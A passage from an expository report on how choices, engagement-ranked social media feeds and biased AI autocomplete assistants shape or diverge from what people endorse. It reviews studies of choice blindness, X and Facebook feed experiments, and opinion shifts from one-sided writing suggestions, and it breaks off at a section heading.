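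But it can't be the full explanation, because someone can know the odds without knowing how much risk she wants to take. On four of the eight lottery pairs, the riskier option offered more money on average, and participants divided much more evenly between the two. If vague preferences were enough to make the earlier choice matter, it should have mattered on those pairs, but it didn't.

The lotteries also differ in what participants could learn from their choices. A participant who chooses a 32% chance of a prize over a 27% chance of the same prize knows exactly why, and learns nothing about her tastes from the choice. Sharot's participants had no good reason for their choices, but the cover story encouraged them to think they had seen the options without being aware of it, so they could take their choices as a sign of what they liked. If people infer their tastes from their behaviour, we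 would expect preferences to change in Sharot's experiment but not with the lotteries. Alós-Ferrer and Granic acknowledge that choices involving a real trade-off might have an effect that the choices in their study didn't, and say that economists still lack a good way to test this.

In the snack experiments, choosing changed bids only when the two snacks had started out at about the same value. Picking an option is therefore unlikely to close someone's selection gap if she likes another option much more. The choice blindness experiments are a partial exception because the faces in some pairs differed clearly in attractiveness, but the experimenter had also misled people about which face they had chosen.

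### Believing the choice was one's own

In choice blindness, people come to like a face they had turned down, so choosing it can't be what raises their opinion of it. Johansson and colleagues conclude that preferences change because people believe they made a certain choice. Sharot's results fit this account, since ratings changed when people thought they had chosen the destination themselves but not when they knew the computer had chosen it.

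This gives us a reason to expect defaults and active choices to affect preferences differently. An employee who joins a pension plan by doing nothing has little reason to think she picked it because she liked it, whereas someone who selects the same plan from a list does. None of these experiments tested that comparison, though, and people can grow attached to things they never chose. In studies of the endowment effect, people who are given an object at random ask more to sell it than others will pay for it.

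Some critics would say that people who miss a swap never had a preference. Johansson and colleagues reply that their participants chose the same face 93% of the time when nobody interfered, which is hard to reconcile with having no preference. They also cite experiments on moral questions in which people caught only about half of the changes to their answers, and doubt that half the population has no opinion on those questions. Both sides may be partly right. A preference can be stable enough that a person gives the same answer twice, yet still change when she sees what looks like good evidence that she had chosen differently.

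### Giving reasons

Participants in the face experiments both believed they had chosen the face and explained why, so the results can't separate the effects of believing and explaining. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues separated these effects for political attitudes in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018). In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly changed some answers to the opposite side. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while the other also had to argue for them. Participants corrected about half of the changes.

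When participants answered the same questions again later in the session and a week afterwards, both groups had moved towards the false answers, and the group that had argued for them had moved considerably further. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same pattern. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the false answers, but people who were more involved in politics didn't correct more of them.

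The larger shift among those who gave arguments may mean that they persuaded themselves. They had to look for points in favour of a position but had no reason to look for points against it, so they ended up with a one-sided set of considerations. If so, asking people to explain a choice before asking whether they stand by it may produce stronger endorsement than asking only the second question. Asking for arguments on both sides would reduce this effect, as would asking some people whether they stand by their choice before they explain it.

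## Social media feeds compared with what users say they value

In the snack and lottery experiments, people made a few choices from menus that the researchers had fixed in advance. Social media users make many small choices, such as whether to read a post or scroll past it, and the platform's software uses them to select the next posts. If those choices are a poor guide to what a user endorses, the posts selected from them may also be a poor match for it.

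### How behaviour becomes a ranking

An engagement-based feed ranks posts by how likely the user is to react to them. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Twitter (now X) was predicting ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including retweeting a post, replying to it and lingering on it for at least two minutes. A simple way to combine such predictions is to multiply each probability by a weight and add up the results:

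score = *w*(like) × Pr(like) + *w*(reply) × Pr(reply) + …

An example with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 20. A user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30. She has a 2% chance of liking an insulting political post and a 2% chance of replying to it, so the post scores 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42. The political post ranks above the photo, although she is ten times as likely to like the photo.

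This method relies on revealed preference, since it treats a reaction to a post as a sign that the user wants to see more like it.

### A user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that what users do can fail to show what they want, even if a platform cares only about their welfare. They compare the platform to a party host who refills an empty bowl of potato chips. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may have eaten them without thinking and now hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else.

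Their model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. It treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, so they play the part of endorsed preferences. Four quantities describe a session on the platform:

- *v* is the average value of a post to the reflective self, while she is still interested.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time it takes to view a post.
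- *q* is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that a post grips the impulsive self, so that she goes on to the next post without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

While the reflective self is interested, she gains *v* − *W* per post, and this phase lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) posts on average. After that she would like to leave, but she keeps scrolling until a post fails to grip her. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) posts on average, and each one costs her *W*. Adding the two phases gives

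average session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

average value = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Raising *p* makes the session longer and less valuable. If the average value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app at all. The table shows what happens with *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Posts viewed | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|
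| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

Now suppose the posts have no hold on her impulsive self but keep her reflective self interested for longer, with *q* at about 0.93. She again views 14 posts, but the session is now worth 7 points to her instead of 1. A platform that records only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

If a platform keeps making its posts harder to stop scrolling through and changes nothing else, use rises steadily until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in this case the feed that produces the longest sessions is worth exactly nothing to the user. This might explain why some of the heaviest users announce that they are deleting their accounts.

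But gripping posts can also be better posts. If *v* rises by 0.4 points for every 1-point rise in *p*, the session's value in the example climbs from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9. A platform could therefore help its users by making the feed somewhat more engaging, but harm them by going further.

With *p* at 0.8, the user has a selection gap of 4 points, because she would endorse leaving after about 10 posts but leaves after about 14. The model contains no preference shift, and Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish it from economic models of addiction, in which past use changes what a person gets out of future use. Researchers can't use the model to determine which real feeds resemble potato chips, so they have to ask the feeds' users.

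### Asking people about tweets from their own feeds

Milli and colleagues surveyed 806 American Twitter users between 11 and 27 February 2023 for a 2025 journal article. Participants installed a browser extension that collected, but did not display, the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then saw all these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

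The chronological tweets are a baseline that already reflects people's choices about whom to follow. If the algorithm shows a user angrier tweets, for example, her choice of accounts can't fully explain the difference. But she might still prefer the angriest tweets from those accounts and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers also needed her opinion of each tweet.

On average, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random chronological one about 52% of the time. Participants rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological political tweets, so an algorithmic one would be rated higher about 45% of the time. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the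 site with the algorithmic feed. That extra time came with tweets that people said they wanted only slightly more overall, and with political tweets that they said they wanted less.

The tweets the algorithm selected were also more partisan, and more of them expressed hostility towards the author's political out-group (the opposing side). Both differences were 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets, the largest difference was in the anger authors expressed, at 0.75 standard deviations. After reading the algorithm's selection, participants felt somewhat worse about their own political out-group, though it is unclear whether such effects last.

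Readers reported that the algorithm's tweets made them feel happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious, so it would be too simple to call the algorithm's selection unpleasant. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the tweets would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, because platforms want people to come back.

The two-self model is mainly about when to stop, while the survey asked about one tweet at a time, so these ratings don't directly test the model. Someone could sincerely want to see each of 40 tweets and still wish she had closed the app after 20. She would rate all 40 tweets well, so a good average rating doesn't rule out overuse.

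The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them. Comparing the two feeds may therefore understate the algorithm's effect.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. For each participant, they took the roughly 20 tweets that person had rated, scored each one 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" or −1 for "no", and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random.

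This feed was less angry, sad and anxious than the algorithm's, and its authors and readers were happier. It was also less partisan and less hostile, but almost all of that improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's political out-group and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed.

The simplest explanation is that people object to hearing from their opponents and to seeing their own side insulted, but don't much mind seeing their opponents insulted. This may be a considered preference. Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study that found the opposite pattern for racial and religious groups, where ranking by engagement increased exposure to the user's own group and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Wanting to hear from one's own political side may therefore be less reflexive than other kinds of favouritism.

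The small pool of tweets limits what we can conclude from this. The algorithm had picked about half of them for their predicted engagement, so the pool may have included few civil, interesting tweets from the other side. A participant who rejected all three opposing tweets in her pool might have welcomed a better one. The simulation can reduce her selection gap among those 20 tweets, but it can't measure the omission gap between them and the rest of Twitter.

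The three-point scale also produced many ties, which can be broken in ways that serve other goals. In another version, the researchers broke ties by favouring tweets without hostility to a political out-group. This greatly reduced the amount of hostile content without increasing exposure to the reader's own side. Since the change affected only tweets with equal scores, the selected tweets rated just as highly with participants as before. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might have even more ties to break this way, although finer ratings would produce fewer.

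### Why X promoted posts that clashed with people's values

A newer study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026), compared feeds with people's general values instead of their opinions of individual posts. It used data from 715 American users of X, collected in September and October 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), participants completed a survey on 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, ranging from humility to hedonism. The researchers then measured the values expressed in each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts the person follows, and "For You" feed, which contains posts selected by X's algorithm.

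The accounts that users followed mostly posted things that matched the users' values, but the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with those values than posts that matched them.

In an article that the technology site Stuff republished, the researchers explain that X's algorithm gave replies much more weight than likes. People mostly reacted to posts by liking them, and they engaged with plenty of posts that matched their values. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but they often went to posts that clashed with the user's values. As in the invented example of the insult and the holiday photo, a user who replied to a few posts she objected to could expect to see more such posts.

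Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, confirmed to X users that the algorithm had once favoured replies. 404 Media quotes him as saying that angry replies had been the largest cause of rage bait, and that a change in July 2026 had reduced rage bait by an order of magnitude. The change gave predicted replies 15 times as much weight when the post came from a friend. His account of the earlier algorithm supports the researchers' explanation, but his claim about the later version can't be tested with the 2024 data.

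The study was observational, so it can't show that a particular user's replies caused her feed to change. X might promote argumentative posts to everyone because they attract replies from users overall, in which case a user who never replied would see them too. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking a random group of users to stop replying for a few weeks and checking whether their feeds changed.

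### Why the clash was stronger for Democrats

The amplified posts were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. In the article on Stuff, the researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to, which would create a stronger feedback loop. Ziv Epstein, who led the study, was more cautious when he told 404 Media that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

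X's algorithm was most likely to amplify posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe, and most likely to demote posts about caring for people, concern for those far away, being dependable and protecting nature. This pattern makes the first possibility worth taking seriously. If the algorithm promoted the same mix to everyone, people who cared most about the demoted values would see the worst mismatch, whatever they replied to.

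*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) also found a political tilt in X's For You feed. Compared with the Following feed, it showed left-leaning users over 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. This makes it more likely that a general tilt explains part of the difference between the parties. But the audit appeared almost two years after Epstein and colleagues collected their data, and X may have changed its algorithm in the meantime.

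Another difficulty is that people disagree about which values a post expresses. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), 1,079 people rated the values in 5,211 posts from X. Everyone who rated one post about invisible disabilities agreed that it expressed concern for all people and did not express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility. Agreement was low overall, and a standard language model's ratings matched people's ratings even less than people's ratings matched each other.

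Random labelling mistakes would normally hide a relationship between posts and users' values instead of creating one, so they probably don't explain the main result. Systematic mistakes could be more of a problem. For example, a tool that tended to miss expressions of caring in angry posts about injustice might report a clash between a post and the user's values where the user saw none.

### Feeds that users rank by their own values

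If engagement is a poor guide to people's values, a platform could ask for those values and rank posts by them. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, built a system that does this with the same 19 values. The language model GPT-4o gives each post a score from 0 to 6 for how strongly it expresses each value. The user gives each value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the system ranks posts by

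score = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*₁₉*v*₁₉

where *w* stands for the user's weights and *v* for the post's scores. Suppose someone gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5, and leaves the rest at zero. A post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for wealth gets 4 − 1 = 3 points. Companies often use weighted sums like this to rank posts, though usually with predicted reactions in place of values.

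In the first experiment, 141 users of X completed a 57-item questionnaire about their values. The system then ranked about 270 posts from each person's For You feed by one of the values the person held most strongly. Participants saw the top 20 posts next to the top 20 from X's ranking, without labels, and judged which feed contained more content reflecting that value. They did this for four values.

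Participants identified the correct feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. About 37% were right all four times, compared with about 6% expected from guessing. Participants were always right about protecting nature, but were right only 47.1% of the time about avoiding upsetting or harming others.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders while watching their feeds change. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report that participants recognised the value-ranked feed 72.6% of the time when they had adjusted one value and 61.5% when they had adjusted several. Accuracy stayed above chance even with all 19 sliders in use. Some decline is to be expected, because a post can fit one of the user's values and conflict with another.

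The new rankings had little in common with X's. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of posts in the same order and −1 when they put every pair in the opposite order. The average was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs. Shuffling the posts at random would also give a value near zero, so a low tau doesn't show that the new order was better.

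The recognition tests provide some evidence that the re-ranked feed at least reflected what users had asked for. But participants only identified a feed and didn't say which one they liked or would keep. Someone could correctly pick out the feed with more "tradition" and still find it dull. The system also re-ranked only posts that X's algorithm had put in the For You feed, so it couldn't show posts the algorithm had left out.

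### Do these gaps show that people don't endorse their feeds?

People's general values may not match what they want from social media. Someone who cares deeply about protecting nature may open X to read about football and be content with a feed that rarely mentions forests. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise this possibility, which is one reason to let people set sliders directly instead of relying on a questionnaire. A post can also clash with a person's values without being unwelcome. Milli's survey is better evidence of which posts are unwelcome because participants answered questions about the actual tweets.

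Survey answers may also be idealised. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults clearly distinguished between posts that attract engagement and posts an ideal feed should prioritise. Their reasoning was partly about what other people ought to see. A person can think a good feed would contain more serious news, for the sake of public life, without wanting to read more of it herself.

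Idealised answers seem less likely to explain what Milli and colleagues found. If people had been trying to sound fair-minded, we would expect them to reject attacks on the other side as well as attacks on their own. But the simulated feed kept about as many attacks on the other side as before. People may still have shaded their answers in other ways.

Replies are harder to interpret. A doctor who corrects a false claim about vaccines may be annoyed by the post and still endorse having replied. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users wanted to see misinformation so that they could discuss it with friends and family. We therefore can't treat every reply to an objectionable post as a lapse by the impulsive self. But a ranking system that treats the doctor's reply as a request for similar posts may also be wrong, because she can endorse her reply without wanting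 to see more false claims.

Asking users about posts one at a time can miss what they want from the feed as a whole. The young adults in the news study thought about the feed's overall diversity and balance, and judged posts partly by what else was in it. A user might say no to each of five posts from the other party and still want a feed that includes one or two of them. If so, ranking by her answers would remove all five and leave her with a feed she doesn't endorse. Epstein told 404 Media that a feed in which everything matches the user's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He also said he suspects many people care about seeing diverse content, though he had no data on it.

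In a stronger test of endorsement, people would use an engagement-ranked feed and a value-ranked feed for a few weeks each, learn how each one selects posts, and then choose between them with neither set as the default. Like the people who tried Bing before choosing a search engine, they would know both options from experience. Researchers should also ask how long people wanted to spend on each feed and compare the answers with the time they actually spent, since someone may endorse every post they see and still regret how long they spent reading.

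## An experiment that switched X's feed algorithm on and off

When researchers compare a feed with its users' values, they take those values as given. A feed might also change what people think, but a single survey can't detect this, because people's views affect whom they follow and what they see. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by assigning feeds at random. They studied 4,965 active American users of X for about seven weeks in summer 2023.

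Each participant had to use either X's chronological "Following" tab or its algorithmic "For You" tab, which also shows posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. Participants earned $2.50 for using their assigned tab and returning for a second survey. X had no part in the study.

### Two experiments in one

Before the study, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned participants to either feed with equal probability, which produced four groups defined by starting feed and assigned feed. Because assignment was random, comparing people who stayed on the chronological feed with those who were moved off it gives the effect of switching the algorithm on. The same comparison among people who started on the algorithmic feed gives the effect of switching it off.

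The effect of switching the algorithm off need not be the reverse of the effect of switching it on. Someone who learns a song from the radio still knows it after turning the radio off.

The table shows the four groups at the end of the study, in percent. (The row for Republican priorities gives average scores, since a person could share some of these priorities and not others.)

| Outcome | Chronological throughout | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm throughout | Algorithm switched off |
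|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Uses X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Finds the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's policy priorities 4.7 points closer to Republican ones, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable rose by 5.5 points, and positive views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points. These estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for policy priorities, for example, runs from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

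Because the survey had so many questions, some differences will appear by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. It moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (interval 0.04 to 0.21). If the answers follow a bell curve, then about 53% of the time a random person who switched would be more conservative than a random person who stayed. In *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026), Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, said the effects are small by the usual conventions but appeared after only seven weeks.

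The experiment didn't detectably change people's party loyalties, wellbeing or affective polarisation, which is the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. The index moved by 0.017 standard deviations, if anything in the conservative direction. The 95% interval for that estimate works out at roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal of the 0.12 shift from switching the algorithm on. This comparison included three times as many people as the one for switching on, so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

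### How secure is the asymmetry?

In the table, the three groups that had recently used the algorithm have similar policy priorities and views of Zelensky, and only the group that stayed on the chronological feed differs. We would expect this pattern if seven weeks with the algorithm were enough to make new users' views similar to those of regular users, and seven weeks without it were too few to undo its effects.

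But the experiment didn't randomize which feed people started on. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more likely to have a college education, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such traits. They acknowledge that people who reject a default may also differ in unmeasured ways, such as a desire for control, and may react differently to the same posts.

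The result also depends on separating people by their starting feed. Hodler (2023), in *Social Media, Well-being, and Political Attitudes*, registered the trial in advance as a comparison between two groups, one for each feed. The public part of the registration doesn't mention dividing people by where they started, and Widmer told Dolan that the team hadn't expected such a one-sided result. If we average the two starting groups according to their size, being on the algorithmic feed shifts the index by only

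0.24 × 0.124 − 0.76 × 0.017 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

A study of this size couldn't distinguish that from zero. There were good reasons to analyse the starting groups separately, but the result disappears in the full sample, which makes replication more important.

Imperfect compliance is less of a worry. About 85% of participants said they always or mostly kept to their assigned feed, and a browser extension confirmed this for 89% of those who ran it. Gauthier and colleagues compared people by assigned feed, so anyone who ignored the instructions probably made the effects look smaller.

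Before the second survey, 22.7% of people who had to switch feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9% of those who didn't. Dropouts could create a false effect if, for instance, liberals were more likely to quit when they got the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how much the estimates could change under extreme assumptions about who had left and concluded that dropouts don't explain the results.

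### From the feed to the follow list

To explain the asymmetry, Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm shows people new accounts, people follow some of them, and posts from those accounts keep appearing after the algorithm is switched off. The evidence is strongest for what the algorithm shows.

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each participant's chronological and algorithmic feeds, and a language model classified them. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had more posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feeds), more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%) and slightly more liberal posts (33.0%, compared with 32.0%).

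Opinions do not seem to have shifted most among the people whose feeds gained the most conservative posts. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one, yet their views barely changed. Republicans and Independents seem to account for most of the shift in opinion, although their share rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative posts are more persuasive to people already disposed to agree with them. It is also possible that losing news coverage mattered more than gaining conservative posts. The sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

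The data on which accounts people followed come from 2,387 participants who shared their account names, of whom only 556 had started on the chronological feed. In that group, people who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 points more likely to follow conservative accounts (interval 0.5 to 7.0). They also followed more conservative activists, but not more liberal ones. The algorithm had promoted both kinds of activist by about 3 points, so exposure alone doesn't explain whom people followed. The researchers collected the lists of followed accounts only once, after the seven weeks, so they inferred new follows by comparing groups and didn't observe people adding accounts.

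The best evidence that the follows matter comes from the chronological tabs of people who had switched the algorithm on. Roughly 24% of the posts in these tabs came from conservative accounts, compared with 15% for people who had stayed on the chronological feed, a difference of 9 percentage points. The chronological tab draws on followed accounts, so the extra posts reflect people's own follows. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. This comparison rests on few people, because only 599 ran the extension at the end and most participants had started on the algorithmic feed.

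Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. We know what people who switched it on would have seen if they had switched it off again, but not whether they would have unfollowed the new accounts after a few weeks, or whether their opinions would have lasted. People who switched the algorithm off kept following similar accounts, but they may have chosen many of those accounts without the algorithm.

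It is also unclear whether following new accounts changed anyone's opinions. People who switched the algorithm on saw posts from those accounts, but the algorithm also showed them posts from accounts they didn't follow, and either could have changed their minds. Researchers could separate the two effects by hiding posts from the newly followed accounts for a random half of these users.

Another puzzle is that many of the people who started on the chronological feed had presumably used the algorithmic feed before, since it is X's default. If the algorithmic feed has a lasting effect, they should already have been affected when the study began. Perhaps X had changed its algorithm since they left, or there were new activists to discover, but we can't tell from the experiment.

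### What the Meta experiments could and couldn't detect

Before this study, the best evidence suggested that feed algorithms had little political effect. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Over three months, their polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes didn't change significantly.

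In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) ran a companion experiment with 23,377 Facebook users. They kept the algorithm but reduced posts from like-minded sources by about a third, and found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes.

These experiments were precise, with confidence intervals for affective polarisation that extended only about 0.03 standard deviations either way, according to Cunningham (2023). But Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, for people who had already been using it. Switching it off should have changed nothing if the algorithm had never affected those people's politics, or if it had changed their views years earlier and the change had lasted. The experiment couldn't distinguish these possibilities, and the switch-off comparison on X couldn't have done so alone.

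The X results make a lasting effect on Facebook more plausible but don't demonstrate one, since neither experiment switched Facebook's algorithm on for people who had been without it. They also give no reason to think that Facebook's algorithm had polarised people, because affective polarisation on X didn't change in either direction. But narrower changes in ranking can affect it. According to Gauthier and colleagues, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) found that moving hostile and anti-democratic posts up or down in people's X feeds changed affective polarisation.

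Gauthier and colleagues also cite experiments that paid people to leave Facebook, but these provide fairly weak support for the role of follows. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the algorithm, so if their explanation is right, leaving should have larger effects than switching the algorithm off. In a 2018 experiment, leaving reduced political polarisation. But Cunningham points out that much of this effect came from a question about how often people had recently seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. In a 2020 experiment, leaving seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold that the researchers had set in advance.

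Algorithms may also have effects that neither the Meta experiments nor the X experiment could measure. Milli and colleagues note that a ranking algorithm can change what people post by rewarding some posts with more attention. Someone who switches to a chronological feed still reads posts by people who write for the algorithm. Cunningham roughly estimates that the total effect of social media on polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the Meta experiments would detect. He still doubts that social media caused most of the growth in American polarisation, partly because the growth began decades before social media existed.

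### Opinions changed, but did people endorse the change?

Gauthier and colleagues measured what people said about politics and which accounts they followed. These measures don't show whether people would stand by their new opinions after learning how the feed had selected the posts that shaped those opinions, or whether they were glad to have found the new accounts.

Following an account shows that a user preferred following it to leaving it alone, at least at that moment, but her follow list would look the same in three different cases. She may have discovered a commentator she had wanted all along and would never have found among the accounts she already followed, in which case the algorithm reduced her omission gap. She may instead have come to want more political argument because the algorithm kept showing it to her, which would be a preference shift if she endorses the new taste. Or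 she may have followed the account on impulse and now scroll past its posts with irritation.

The changes in opinion are equally hard to interpret. Someone may give immigration a higher priority because she has learned accurate facts about it, read false claims, or heard about it more often. Her new view would deserve more trust than the old one if it came from accurate facts, and less if it came from false claims. The survey didn't distinguish between these explanations. Neither the heavier use of X among people who switched the algorithm on nor their unchanged wellbeing shows whether they endorsed the change.

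### Why a chronological feed isn't neutral

Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, as Milli's Twitter survey did, can miss part of the algorithm's effect if the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow.

Suppose conservative accounts write 15 of every 100 posts in a user's chronological feed. She switches to an algorithmic feed, where they write 26, and follows some of the new accounts. Her chronological feed now contains 24 posts from conservative accounts. A researcher who compares her two feeds today finds a difference of 2 posts and concludes that the algorithm hardly matters. Compared with the feed she started with, the difference is 11. (The 15 and 24 match the averages from the X experiment, and the 26 is invented.)

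Solomon Messing, who worked on an earlier study of news exposure on Facebook, describes a similar problem in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'*. He had written that people's choices influenced their exposure more than algorithms did, and critics objected that this ignored the systems that recommend friends. The platform selects which friends to suggest before a person chooses whether to accept them.

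Returning to the chronological tab removes the algorithm's ranking, but it doesn't restore the feed a user would have had if she had never used the algorithm. To get closer to that feed, she would have to decide which of the accounts she follows to keep, and her time on the algorithmic feed may have changed which ones she wants.

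## AI assistants that suggest words, products and answers

A social media feed selects from posts that other people have written, while an AI assistant can also write the options, describe them and leave some out, in what looks like an ordinary conversation. This makes its influence harder to see than the order of a list, and researchers have had to build their own assistants to measure it.

### Autocomplete that takes a side

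Autocomplete suggests one way to continue a sentence, which the writer can accept or ignore, and offers a new suggestion whenever she pauses. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of one-sided suggestions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

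Participants with an assistant were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue for its side, although they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of participants whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. The critical assistant shifted opinions about as far in the other direction.

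Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask participants what they had thought before the task, because asking beforehand might have made people feel committed to their first answer. They found that the assistant had affected these recalled opinions too, so a person who compares her current view with her memory of the old one may underestimate how much her opinion has changed.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports a stronger test, with 2,582 people in two preregistered experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group wrote unaided. A second received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5, about 24 words at a time, all favouring the tests.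 A third read a list of the assistant's arguments and then wrote without suggestions. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group's opinions were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than the unaided group's. Reading the list had a smaller effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* quotes a typical suggestion, which completed "In my view" with a claim that the death penalty violates the American constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw biased suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the assistant's position, while the control group's opinions did not change.

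### Is it the arguments or the writing?

Autocomplete changed people's minds more than the list of arguments did, so the arguments alone don't seem to explain its effect. Williams-Ceci and colleagues think the extra effect comes from people putting a biased view into their own writing. People may then adjust their opinion to match what they wrote, or infer their opinion from it, much as people in the choice blindness experiments came to like a face they thought they had chosen.

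But the list also differed from autocomplete in timing. Participants read the list once, before they started, while the suggestions appeared just when they were looking for something to say. An argument may be more persuasive at that moment.

About 30% of the autocomplete users accepted none of the suggestions, and their opinions also shifted. These people selected themselves, so comparing them with the whole control group does not isolate the effect of the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, though, people accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant disagreed with them. If the same was true here, those who accepted nothing probably started out further from the assistant's position, which should have made a shift harder to find. Ignored suggestions might still influence what someone types, for instance by reminding her of a point she then puts in her own words.

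### Why warnings didn't help

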